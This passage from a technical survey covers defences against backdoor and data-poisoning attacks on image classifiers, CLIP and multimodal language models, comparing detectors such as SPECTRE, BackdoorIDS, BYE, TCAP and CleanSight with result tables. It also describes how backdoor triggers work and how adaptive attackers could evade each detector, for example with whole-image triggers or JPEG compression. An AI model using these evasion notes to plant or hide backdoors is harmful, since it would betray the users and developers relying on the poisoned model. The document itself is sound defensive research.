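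They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. The trigger was a coloured mark of one or a few pixels. When they added 500 poisoned images to one class, at most seven remained after the removal step in any of the eight attacks in their main results. When they added 250, between none and 57 remained. After retraining, the trigger worked at most one percentage point more often than on a network trained only on clean images.

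The 57 poisoned samples that the method missed came from the weakest backdoor, which had an ASR of 74.2%. It missed none in the four attacks with 250 images and an ASR above 97%. A poisoned sample that the network has barely learned to treat differently also has a weak signature, so the missed samples tend to be less dangerous than one would expect from their number. This holds for attackers who ignore the defence, but an adaptive attacker can aim for a strong backdoor with a weak signature.

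The algorithm always produces false positives because it removes a fixed number of images from every class, including the nine clean ones. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images per class, so even a perfect run discards 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images, a false positive rate of 7%. This had little effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy, which stayed between 92% and 93%.

The direction of greatest variance may also be unrelated to the poison. Suppose that clean samples have a variance of 100 along direction A, perhaps because of lighting, and 1 along direction B. A poisoned group that makes up 5% of the class and lies 6 units away along B raises the variance along B to only about 2.7. SVD therefore returns A, and the resulting scores don't separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

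*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the data, which means rescaling every direction so that clean samples vary equally along all of them. In the example, A then has a variance of 1 and B still has 2.7, so the poison stands out. But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and rescaling by the variance of the whole class would shrink B to 1 as well and hide the poison again. *SPECTRE* therefore uses robust statistics, which are estimates that a minority of bad samples cannot shift far. Hayase and colleagues report that the method removed the backdoor completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeeded, including in cases that earlier methods could not handle.

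### Latent separability

All three methods assume that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in latent space, a property called latent separability. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed this assumption for a range of existing attacks, then built attacks that violate it.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more general objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*: a trigger need not differ from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered data is more likely to answer "cat" when someone adds a hat to a picture of something else. The unaltered data also contains triggers. Adding a tennis ball to another picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis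 ball". They conclude that no defence can work without some assumption about the data or the attack.

They prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which each additional example changes the model's predictions most. The advantage of this assumption is that an attacker can violate it only by using a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature. But measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. They trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of a dataset to illustrate the strength of one small red square, and their practical detector uses an approximation.

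The objection means that a distinct group of samples is only a reason to look closer. Chen and colleagues help the user do this by showing a mosaic of each group's images, or the main topics of its texts. In their traffic-sign data, the poisoned group's mosaic showed stop signs with sticky notes, all labelled as speed limits.

### What changes in a multimodal model

An MLLM's training data has no class labels, only questions and free-text answers. Labels let a classifier's defender search one class at a time, where the samples resemble one another and the poison makes up a larger share. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned images were 4.8% of their class but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. Without labels, the required distance between the centres of the clean and poisoned samples would grow from about 11σ to about 35σ, and σ itself would rise because images of ten kinds of object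 vary more than images of one.

The defender could instead group samples by their answers, though how much this helps depends on the attack. If every poisoned answer describes a pink elephant flying in the sky, grouping by answer puts the poisoned samples together, and anyone who reads the answers will see the problem without clustering any images. Refusals are harder because a normal training set also contains legitimate ones, so clustering the images within the refusal group could be useful. Compliant answers to harmful requests may share no wording, so grouping by answer might not collect them.

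To cluster post-connector representations, a defender would first tune the connector on the suspect data, as in the 2018 methods, and then run every training image through the encoder and the connector. For LLaVA-1.5 the result is 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers per image, about 2.4 million numbers in all. The defender has to pool these into something that a clustering algorithm can compare, and each option has a cost:

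- Averaging the 576 vectors is cheap but dilutes small triggers. If a trigger shifts four vectors by the same amount, the average moves by only 1/144 of that.
- Taking the largest value in each of the 4,096 positions preserves a strong local signal, but an unusual patch of ordinary image can dominate it.
- Joining the vectors end to end loses nothing. It works best when the trigger always appears in the same place, and it needs about 47 gigabytes for 10,000 images at two bytes per number.
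- Clustering the vectors individually lets a small trigger stand out from its surroundings. But if 1,000 of 10,000 images are poisoned and the trigger covers four patches, only 0.07% of the vectors contain it.

Clustering on averages, the obvious first choice, will probably do no better on the icon than the *ProjLens* probe, which also used averages and did poorly even after training on labelled examples, which a clustering algorithm doesn't have. Clustering has a much better chance of detecting the oil-painting style, but it would also group any legitimate oil paintings in the data with the poisoned ones. A Q-Former makes pooling easier because each of its 32 vectors can draw on the whole image, and together they contain fewer than 25,000 numbers.

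The results of clustering also depend on the distance measure. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, while Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between them, also reflects their lengths. The shift that *ProjLens* found varied mainly in size, so cosine similarity could miss part of it, but Wang and colleagues' isolated region is easy to describe by direction alone.

K-means with two groups does not suit a mixed training set, because the two groups may be photographs and documents rather than clean and poisoned samples. DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, does not need the number of groups to be set in advance. It links samples that lie within a chosen radius of one another and leaves isolated ones unassigned. It could find 50 variants of one photograph, as in Wang and colleagues' poisoned pool, but it would also find every clean photograph that a web crawler had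 collected 50 times.

Neither version of Wang and colleagues' connector study tested a clustering detector, and the developer in their scenario would have no poisoned dataset to cluster. The experiments below all examine image encoders, mostly CLIP, so they offer only indirect evidence of how clustering would work on a connector's output.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's training data

CLIP's training data also lacks class labels. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that detectors designed for labelled data can fail on poisoned CLIP data, while general-purpose outlier detectors identify the poisoned samples with high accuracy.

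These detectors score each sample by its neighbourhood in latent space. The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The local outlier factor compares the density around a sample with the density around its neighbours, so a rare but legitimate subject doesn't count as an outlier merely because few images resemble it. In a poisoned CLIP model, poisoned samples have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones.

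Poisoned samples that cluster together can still get high local outlier scores if k is large enough. Suppose 50 poisoned samples lie close together and far from everything else. If k is 16, each one's 16th neighbour is another poisoned sample, and the neighbourhood looks dense. If k is 100, the 100th neighbour is a distant clean sample, and the score rises. Searching for neighbours in a small random subset of the dataset has the same effect, because the subset will contain few other poisoned samples. Local outlier scores therefore work best when poison is rare, whereas Spectral Signatures needs enough of it to affect the variance.

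The method can clean CC3M, a web dataset of about three million image–caption pairs, in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. It can also help remove accidental triggers, even from data that nobody has attacked. It worked less well on Vision Transformers, the type of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, and against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have plausible captions.

### Masking one image step by step

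A user who downloads a finished encoder has no training data to cluster. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes many masked versions of a single incoming image and clusters their embeddings, the vectors that the encoder produces for whole images. According to the paper, a trigger takes over the encoder's attention, so masking other parts of the image hardly changes the embedding. Once the mask hides enough of the trigger, the encoder responds to the rest of the image and the embedding changes sharply. The embedding of a clean image should change gradually as more of the image is masked.

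The software divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and masks them one at a time in random order. It keeps the first three quarters of the resulting images, because later ones have lost so much content that even a clean image's embedding changes abruptly. The average distance between the first five embeddings, multiplied by a scaling factor, gives the radius for DBSCAN. If the embeddings form more than one cluster, the software flags the image. The scaling factor was 5 for smaller encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

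Huang and colleagues tested their method on five poisoned encoders and compared it with DeDe and PatchProcessing. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their embeddings and flags images that it reconstructs poorly. PatchProcessing drops and shuffles parts of an image and checks whether the predicted label changes.

| Attack | Encoder | BackdoorIDS TPR | BackdoorIDS FPR | DeDe TPR | PatchProcessing TPR |
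|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 74.7% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 83.0% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder | 97.0% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 41.0% |

BackdoorIDS catches more triggered images than either competing method in every row of the table. It performs worst on Drupe, but about half of the Drupe images it missed did not activate the backdoor anyway.

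The FPR is far too high for ordinary use, although Huang and colleagues call it low. At the rates reported for LLaVA-1.5, if 100 images in a million were triggered, only about one in 2,450 flagged images would be a triggered one. Rejecting the flagged images cut BadVision's ASR from 99% to 3%, but it also lowered the captioning score on clean images from 85.3 to 68.7, because each rejected image counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues report that basing the radius on more than five embeddings can bring the FPR close to zero while keeping the TPR well above that of the other methods. The figures in the table do not use that setting.

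The check takes 3.2 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, which adds about a third to the model's response time. Strong JPEG compression defeats it in one case, BadCLIP on the ViT encoder, where detection failed once the JPEG quality setting fell below 40 out of 100. If the trigger survives that much compression, an attacker can avoid detection by saving the image at low quality.

BadVision poisons the encoder, and BackdoorIDS clusters the encoder's output. A poisoned connector behind a clean encoder leaves that output unchanged, so BackdoorIDS as published could not detect it. A defender could apply the same masking procedure and cluster the post-connector representations instead, but these may not change abruptly, because LLaVA's projector has no attention mechanism for a trigger to take over. The abrupt change might appear only in the language model's answer.

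### Matching an image with paraphrases of its caption

CLIP places images and texts in one latent space, so a defender can also compare images with texts. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* describes BDetCLIP, which relies on the finding that the representation of a triggered image is largely insensitive to changes in the text that describes a class. In *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare how well an image matches a caption and its paraphrases. A photograph of a dog should match both "a photo of a dog" and other phrases with the same meaning. A triggered image matches the attacker's chosen caption but lies further from its paraphrases, presumably because the poisoned training taught CLIP to connect the trigger with particular words rather than with their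 meaning.

The detector takes the caption that CLIP predicts for an image and collects variants with the same meaning. It uses the variants' representations to construct a low-dimensional subspace, a flat region of latent space that approximates where texts with this meaning lie. It then finds the part of this subspace that best separates clean from triggered images and flags any image too far from that part.

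Song and colleagues report that the method clearly outperforms earlier detectors. The available figures come second-hand from Papernotes' *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, an apparently machine-written summary. It gives an average AUROC of 0.922 over seven attacks on ImageNet, and 0.858 and 0.873 on two collections of drawings and other renderings of ImageNet's subjects. Results were weaker against SIG, an older attack developed for ordinary classifiers. An attacker who varied the wording of the poisoned captions might train CLIP to associate the trigger with the captions' meaning, which would weaken the signal.

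The test requires a model that scores how well an image and a text match, which a connector doesn't do. But when only the connector is poisoned, the defender still has a clean CLIP and can use it to compare the image with the MLLM's answer. A photograph of a street should match "a pink elephant flying in the sky" very poorly, with or without paraphrases. The comparison would be much less useful against the refusal backdoor, because "I'm sorry" doesn't describe an image.

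## Can attention patterns pick out poisoned fine-tuning data?

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads images, questions and answers, and the provider tunes an MLLM on them. Suppose a customer who wants a model to answer questions about satellite photographs buys 10,000 examples from outside contractors, and one contractor has poisoned 1,000 of them. The provider can inspect every example, but it has no satellite examples it knows are clean. It also doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what one would look like.

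Two recent defences fine-tune the model on the suspect data and then examine its attention. Every attention head in the language model assigns a weight to each input token, and the weights add up to one. If a backdoored model relies on the trigger to choose its answer, the trigger should receive an unusually large share of the attention.

### Attention collapse

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, compared attention maps for clean and poisoned images. On clean images, attention was spread over the regions relevant to the question. On poisoned ones, it moved to the trigger in some of the layers, an effect they call attention collapse. Their filter, BYE (for "Believe Your Eyes"), searches for this effect in six steps:

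1. Tune the model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training sample through the tuned model. At each layer, record the attention from the first answer token to each image token, averaged over the layer's heads.
3. Compute the entropy of these weights, which measures how widely the attention is spread.
4. For each layer, fit a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the entropies of all the samples. Keep the layer only if the two are far enough apart.
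5. Average each sample's entropy over the layers kept, and fit a two-part mixture to the averages.
6. Drop the samples in the low-entropy group and tune the model again on the rest.

If the attention weights of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, rescaled to add up to one, are a₁ to a₅₇₆, the entropy is

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + a₅₇₆ ln a₅₇₆).

It reaches its maximum, ln 576 = 6.36, when all the weights are equal. Suppose the question is about a dog that covers 100 patches. The model puts 80% of its attention on the dog and spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining 476 patches. Each dog patch gets 0.008 and each other patch about 0.00042, so

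H = −(100 × 0.008 × ln 0.008 + 476 × 0.00042 × ln 0.00042) = 5.42.

The trigger in the study was a black square in the centre of the image, with sides 1/16 as long as the image's shorter side. In a square image at LLaVA-1.5's resolution, it is 21 pixels wide and touches four patches. If those four receive 90% of the attention and the other 572 share the rest,

H = −(4 × 0.225 × ln 0.225 + 572 × 0.000175 × ln 0.000175) = 2.21.

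Attention spread evenly over nine patches would have about the same entropy, while the equivalent for the dog is 225 patches. Low entropy does not prove that a sample is poisoned, because a question about the time on a distant clock could concentrate attention just as much.

BYE therefore needs layers where the samples divide clearly into two groups. It measures the separation as

|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

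where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two Gaussians and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The cut-off is 2.0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, for example, the means must be at least 0.85 apart.

### BYE's results on patches

The researchers tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, poisoning 10% of the training samples. The datasets were ScienceQA (science questions), IconQA (questions about diagrams), Flickr30k (photographs to caption) and RSVQA (satellite images). The false positive rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

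| Model | Dataset | TPR | FPR | ASR, before → after | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 94.7% | 0.1% | 97.3% → 0.05% | 91.7 → 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 86.4% | 0.01% | 87.9% → 0% | 80.5 → 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 80.3% | 0.4% | 82.8% → 1.4% | 71.0 → 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RSVQA | 99.4% | 0.02% | 99.9% → 0% | 72.0 → 72.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 97.9% | 0.9% | 97.1% → 9.0% | 91.5 → 92.1 |
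| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 91.0% | 0.1% | 92.1% → 6.9% | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 82.0% | 0.4% | 76.6% → 12.4% | 48.6 → 47.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | RSVQA | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% → 7.2% | 65.2 → 66.1 |

The filter removes less than 1% of the clean samples, and the retrained models perform about as well as before. Discarding 20% of the samples at random left the ASR above 76% in every case. Missing fewer poisoned samples didn't always mean a lower ASR, however. On RSVQA, BYE missed about two of the 1,000 poisoned samples with InternVL2.5 and about six with LLaVA-1.5, yet the ASR was 7.2% with InternVL2.5 and zero with LLaVA-1.5.

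BYE's performance depends on which layers it uses. Its precision on ScienceQA fell from 98.8% to 48.1% when it used all of them, and no layer qualified at a cut-off of 3.0. Rong and colleagues compared cut-offs using the poison labels, which a provider would not have, but every cut-off they tried between 1.0 and 2.5 gave an F1 of at least 93%.

BYE also kept the ASR after retraining below 1.2% against patches in random positions, checkerboard patches and several patches in one image, but the FPR rose to about 2.6% for checkerboard and scattered patches. The scattered patches were meant to imitate an adaptive attacker, but such an attacker could also use triggers other than patches.

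### Triggers that cover the whole image

A faint pattern blended into the whole image is harder to detect from attention entropy. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) explain why in *TCAP* with a calculation. If the model attends equally to the k image tokens that contain the trigger, and to no others, the entropy of the rescaled weights is ln k. This is 1.39 for a patch that touches four tokens and 6.36, the maximum, for a trigger that covers all 576. The model can therefore give all of its attention to a trigger that covers the whole image without any fall in entropy.

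The calculation is idealised, since a model might recognise a blended pattern from one corner of it. But the same study's experiments with BYE support the conclusion. On ScienceQA with LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, BYE caught only 14.3% of the samples with a blended trigger, and only 1.6% of the samples it removed were poisoned. This implies it kept about 530 of the 622 poisoned samples and discarded almost all of the 5,596 clean ones. After retraining, the model's accuracy on clean questions was zero and the ASR was 100%. The poisoned samples apparently ended up in the high-entropy group, which BYE assumes is clean.

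### Attention divided three ways

Liu, Fang and Cong instead propose TCAP, a filter that adds up each head's attention from the first answer token to the system text, the image and the user's question. It does not use the location of attention within the image. The system text includes the general instructions and the markers that separate parts of the conversation. In a few heads in the later layers, poisoned samples had an unusual split of attention among the three. Some of these heads shifted attention from the system text to the image, and others did the opposite.

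To find such heads without knowing which samples are poisoned, TCAP uses the share of attention that goes to the system text, which is a stable baseline because it is the same in every sample. For each head in the last eight layers, TCAP fits mixtures of one to five Gaussians to these shares and chooses the number that best balances fit against complexity. Allowing more than two helps because a small poisoned group can be hard to detect beside a large, irregular clean one. TCAP treats the minority part of each mixture as suspicious, measures how much it overlaps with the rest, and keeps the ten heads with the least overlap.

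Each of the ten heads then votes on whether each sample is poisoned. The Dawid–Skene method, a statistical technique for combining fallible judgements, weights the votes. It starts with a guess at which samples are poisoned, estimates each head's error rates from that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats.

To see why weighting helps, suppose that 10% of samples are poisoned. Head A flags 95% of poisoned samples and 1% of clean ones, while head B flags 60% and 20%. If only A flags a sample, the odds that it is poisoned are

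(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.95 / 0.01) × (0.4 / 0.8) = 5.3,

a probability of 84%. If only B flags it, the probability is under 2%. A simple majority vote would have called both cases a tie. The method assumes that the heads make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for heads in the same model, so the probabilities may be overconfident.

The next table compares the F1 scores of the two filters on ScienceQA, again with 10% of the samples poisoned. The BadNet trigger is a patch. The other triggers affect the whole image: Blend mixes in a second picture, SIG adds a faint wave pattern, WaNet warps the image slightly, and FTrojan alters fine detail.

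| Trigger | InternVL2.5, BYE / TCAP | LLaVA-NeXT, BYE / TCAP | Qwen3-VL, BYE / TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.9% / 100% | 6.7% / 99.9% | 25.1% / 96.4% |
| Blend | 0% / 98.3% | 2.8% / 98.9% | 15.9% / 95.0% |
| SIG | 9.9% / 92.1% | 7.7% / 89.7% | 9.8% / 86.8% |
| WaNet | 4.0% / 99.2% | 8.4% / 81.6% | 16.6% / 93.4% |
| FTrojan | 9.6% / 85.2% | 9.2% / 88.2% | 17.3% / 82.9% |

BYE's F1 was below 18.2%, the score of a filter that flags every sample, on all twelve combinations of model and whole-image trigger. TCAP's true positive rate ranged from 70% to 100%, and its false positive rate was at most about 1.4%.

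The researchers also tested retraining on five datasets with the Blend trigger. After TCAP filtered the data, the ASR was below 7% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. In the other, Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, TCAP missed about 44 poisoned samples and the ASR was 15.6%. Scores on clean questions fell by at most 0.5 points, but InternVL2.5's captioning score fell from 65.4 to 61.2. With BYE, the ASR ranged from 14.4% to 100%.

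TCAP can also find triggers in the question. BYE has no obvious way to detect these because it measures only attention to the image. TCAP found every sample in which the question began with "Hello!". When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, TCAP's F1 was between 87.6% and 99.9%, and the ASR after retraining ranged from 0% to 23.9%.

However, TCAP is sensitive to its settings. Against SIG, its F1 was 89.7% with ten heads, 62.1% with eight and 1.4% with six. Searching all the layers instead of the last eight reduced the F1 to 13.7%. The researchers used the same settings for all three models, which suggests that the settings transfer somewhat, but a provider with an unfamiliar model could not check them without labelled poisoned examples.

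### Does a trigger draw attention to itself?

Other work supports the idea for patch triggers. In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a black square drew attention mainly in the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, while the shallow layers behaved much as they did on clean images. This evidence is not fully independent of BYE, because one of BYE's lead authors also worked on *PurMM* and both papers used the same trigger and models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect, "attention focus drifting", in backdoored text models.

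BYE's performance on patches in newer models is the weakest point in the attention-collapse hypothesis. BYE caught only 7.4% of the poisoned samples with LLaVA-NeXT. It caught 99.9% with Qwen3-VL, but the published precision implies that it also removed about 65% of the clean samples. A faulty reimplementation of BYE probably doesn't explain these results, since the same software achieved an F1 of 97.9% with InternVL2.5.

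Averaging across heads may be part of the problem. If one head in a layer of 32 puts all its attention on four patches and the others spread theirs evenly, the entropy of the average falls only from 6.36 to 6.32. BYE could therefore miss a backdoor that relies on a few heads, even if those heads attend only to the trigger. *EntropyScan* (2026), which uses visual attention entropy to judge whole models instead of samples, might have the same weakness.

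When a trigger covers the whole image, attention to the trigger can't be distinguished from attention to the image, so the remaining signal is how attention is divided between image and text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that triggers move attention from text to image. TCAP's results only partly agree, because some of its most useful heads shift attention away from the image.

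Liu, Fang and Cong suggest that heads attend less to the system text in order to bypass its safety rules. But the prompts they list for their datasets contain no safety rules, only instructions such as to answer with the letter of the correct option. The target output, "Backdoor Attack!", violates that instruction. Heads might therefore attend less to the system text because the model is about to answer in the wrong format, whatever the trigger looks like. This would explain why TCAP works for so many triggers, but it would also mean that TCAP detects unusual answers rather than triggers. One way to test this would be to run TCAP on a clean dataset in which a tenth of the answers are "This question cannot be answered" and check whether it flags those samples.

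Both studies also used a fixed target output, which makes detection easier than in many real cases because the repeated answers alone would reveal the poisoned data. Attention patterns are most useful when the poisoned answers are varied and plausible, but neither study tested that case. *BYORn* (2026) looks for answers that are implausible for the image and question according to a pretrained model, and replaces them with the model's own answers during tuning. Plausible poisoned answers would presumably be difficult for this method as well.

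It is also unclear how well the results apply to connectors. TCAP argues that poisoned tuning repurposes heads in the language model. That can't happen when a company trains only the connector, as in *ProjLens*, because the heads do not change. A poisoned connector could still produce vectors that attract attention from unchanged heads, but neither study measured this.

### The cost of tuning twice

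BYE and TCAP both need a complete tuning run before they can filter anything. Both studies used LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights and leaves the original ones fixed. BYE's first run made three passes over ScienceQA's 6,218 samples, processing 18,654 in total, and its second run processed about 16,900. Between the runs, every sample went through the model once more to record its attention. Training compute therefore almost doubles. This was manageable on the four RTX 4090 graphics processors that Rong and colleagues used, but LLaVA-1.5's own tuning stage would need roughly twenty more hours on eight A100s.

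*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra run by filtering the data before any tuning. It uses an unmodified public CLIP model to compare each sample with its neighbours. A sample looks suspicious if, for example, similar images come with very different texts, or if an uncommon phrase recurs across unrelated images. Across nine attacks on MLLM tuning, it caught an average of 97.9% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of clean ones. Several of these attacks use plausible image–text pairs, so they test subtle poisoning better than a fixed phrase does.

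TraceGuard also discarded 5–10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% in a clean mixed one. BYE should do better on clean data, because it need not remove anything if no layer passes the cut-off, but its published tests all used poisoned datasets. TCAP always takes the ten best heads, even if none of them separates the samples well, so it may be more prone to false alarms. All these tests also involved fairly large pools of poisoned samples. TCAP's lowest poisoning rate was 5%, and TraceGuard missed the poison at the lower rates tested.

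### Weakening the backdoor during tuning

A provider can also keep all the samples and change how the model learns from them. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a backdoored model gives the same answer to a triggered image even after someone alters a small part of it. The wording of a normal caption should vary more.

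Their software copies each training image, picks a random patch covering 1–5% of the copy's area, and masks the patch, scrambles it or replaces it with noise. The model processes both versions, and the software adds three penalties to the usual training loss. The first grows when the model's internal features differ between the versions, which discourages reliance on a small region. The second grows when the predicted probabilities for the answer's tokens are too similar. The third discourages extreme confidence, which the second could otherwise encourage.

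The second penalty applies to clean samples too, even though a model that recognises a dog should give "dog" a high probability in both versions. Fang and colleagues argue that the penalty has little effect on clean samples, but OpenFlamingo's captioning score on clean images fell from 98.9 to 89.4. They tested only captioning, where several wordings can be correct. The penalty might harm performance more on multiple-choice questions, which have one correct letter.

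Each attack poisoned 5% of the training data and counted as successful if the output contained the word "banana". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. LowFrequency hides its trigger in gradual changes across the image, InputAware generates a different trigger for each image, and DualKey needs two triggers at once.

| Trigger | OpenFlamingo, no defence | OpenFlamingo, defended | Otter, defended | BLIP-2, defended |
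|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.9% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| Blended | 98.5% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| LowFrequency | 98.9% | 38.7% | 42.8% | 40.1% |
| WaNet | 96.7% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 46.2% |
| InputAware | 98.1% | 27.1% | 32.8% | 30.6% |
| DualKey | 98.9% | 30.7% | 35.3% | 34.0% |

The method does not depend on attention, and whole-image triggers were not consistently harder or easier to suppress than patches. Blended was the hardest to suppress, but LowFrequency and WaNet were both easier than the BadNets patch. The paper names InputAware as another difficult case, although InputAware's ASR fell the most.

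Every sample goes through the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training, much as it does with BYE or TCAP. Even in the best case, more than a quarter of triggered images still produce the attacker's word. The method therefore makes more sense alongside a filter, for poisoned samples that the filter misses, than in place of one. Fang and colleagues did not test that combination.

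## Can a triggered input be caught while the model is running?

Suppose a company runs an MLLM with a connector from an outside supplier. It has no training data to examine, and requests arrive one at a time. It has a few seconds to judge whether each image contains a trigger that nobody at the company has seen. It can refuse suspicious requests, or try to remove the trigger's influence and answer anyway.

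BackdoorIDS, which clusters masked copies of each image, works in this setting, but it wrongly flagged about a quarter of clean images on LLaVA-1.5. Newer methods instead use the language model's attention, output probabilities or written reasoning.

### Attention to the image and attention to the question

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* shows that a poisoned connector can redirect the attention of an unaltered language model, a question BYE and TCAP left open. The researchers tuned only LLaVA-1.5's connector on poisoned data. In the middle layers of a vision-language model, image tokens normally receive much less attention than text tokens, but triggered images reversed this balance. When the researchers spread the attention evenly over all image tokens, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still in the image.

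Their defence, CleanSight, has five steps:

1. Choose a few middle layers in which the model begins to combine image and text. For LLaVA-1.5 these are layers 10 to 12.
2. For each attention head in these layers, divide the attention that goes to the image by the attention that goes to the user's prompt. With 32 heads per layer, this gives 96 ratios.
3. Measure how far the ratios are from those of 200 clean inputs.
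4. If the distance is too large, find every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of any head's attention in layer 12.
5. Hide these tokens from all later layers and let the model answer without them.

The distance is

d = √(Σ((sₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²),

where sₖ is the input's k-th ratio, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that ratio over the clean inputs. An input is suspicious if its d exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean inputs' distances. Because of the squaring, a head that turns away from the image raises d as much as one that turns towards it. This is useful because TCAP found heads of both kinds.

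The study's main tests covered six attacks on four datasets. Without a defence the ASR was between 92% and 100%, and with CleanSight it was at most 4.7%. The triggers included patches, a blended picture, WaNet's slight warping and ISSBA, a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The study's supplement gives detection rates for three of the attacks:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, before → after | TPR | FPR |
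|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 50% | 100% → 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Blended picture | 50% | 100% → 0% | 100% | 5% |
| ISSBA | 50% | 98.8% → 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Patch | 1% | 100% → 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Blended picture | 1% | 87.5% → 2.7% | 97% | 1% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 57.0% → 2.3% | 97% | 7% |

The threshold was set at the 99th percentile of 200 clean inputs, which should produce a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual rate was as high as 7%. That percentile is a rough estimate because it depends on the two or three most unusual inputs. With only about ten clean inputs, the false positive rate was around 20%.

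A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that refuses flagged requests, because the user still gets an answer. When the researchers pruned every clean input, LLaVA's score on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from about 63 to 52. The pruning is probably drastic, because a head that spread just 6% of its attention evenly over the 576 image tokens would put every one of them above the 0.0001 threshold. The model can still answer because the earlier layers have passed some of the image's content to the text tokens.

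The paper says performance on clean inputs is almost unchanged, which is true of most of its results but not all. Under the VLOOD attack, the score on OKVQA, another question set, fell from 66.5 to 53.3, and a captioning score fell from 104.2 to 85.9. A false positive rate of a few per cent could not cause such losses. The VQAv2 score rose by 11 points under the same attack, which pruning cannot easily explain either, so some of these scores may be unreliable.

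CleanSight also reduced the ASR to zero on InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former, on Qwen2-VL and on four sizes of Qwen3-VL. The researchers then tested it against three adaptive attackers, who trained their backdoors to keep the attention ratios close to normal or to spread attention evenly over the image. The ASR after defence was at most 7.4%. They conclude that a backdoor cannot hide the shift in attention and still work, but three attempts by the defence's own developers are weak evidence for such a general claim. They report no timings, but the extra delay should be small because the model computes these attention weights anyway.

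### Removing the tokens that attract attention

PurMM, the defence that Jiang and colleagues built on their finding about deep-layer attention, also removes image tokens. It compares an image's tokens with one another, so it needs no clean inputs as a reference.

PurMM first runs the model on the request and, in every layer, averages the attention that each image token receives. It then uses k-means to split each layer's tokens into groups by this average and marks the group with the highest average. The marked tokens from all layers are the suspects. There are too many of them, since every image has some tokens that attract more attention than others. PurMM therefore arranges the tokens in a grid, as in the image, and keeps a suspect only if the deeper half of the layers marked it or one of its direct neighbours. Finally, it sets the post-connector vectors of the remaining suspects to zero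 and generates the answer again.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with a black square in the centre of the image. The clean score is accuracy for the two question sets and CIDEr for Flickr30k.

| Model | Dataset | ASR, before → after | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 99.6% → 0.8% | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 84.4% → 4.0% | 82.3 → 80.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 83.0% → 5.4% | 71.2 → 66.2 |
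| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 97.5% → 8.5% | 97.9 → 90.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 93.1% → 31.5% | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 85.5% → 27.3% | 47.8 → 46.2 |

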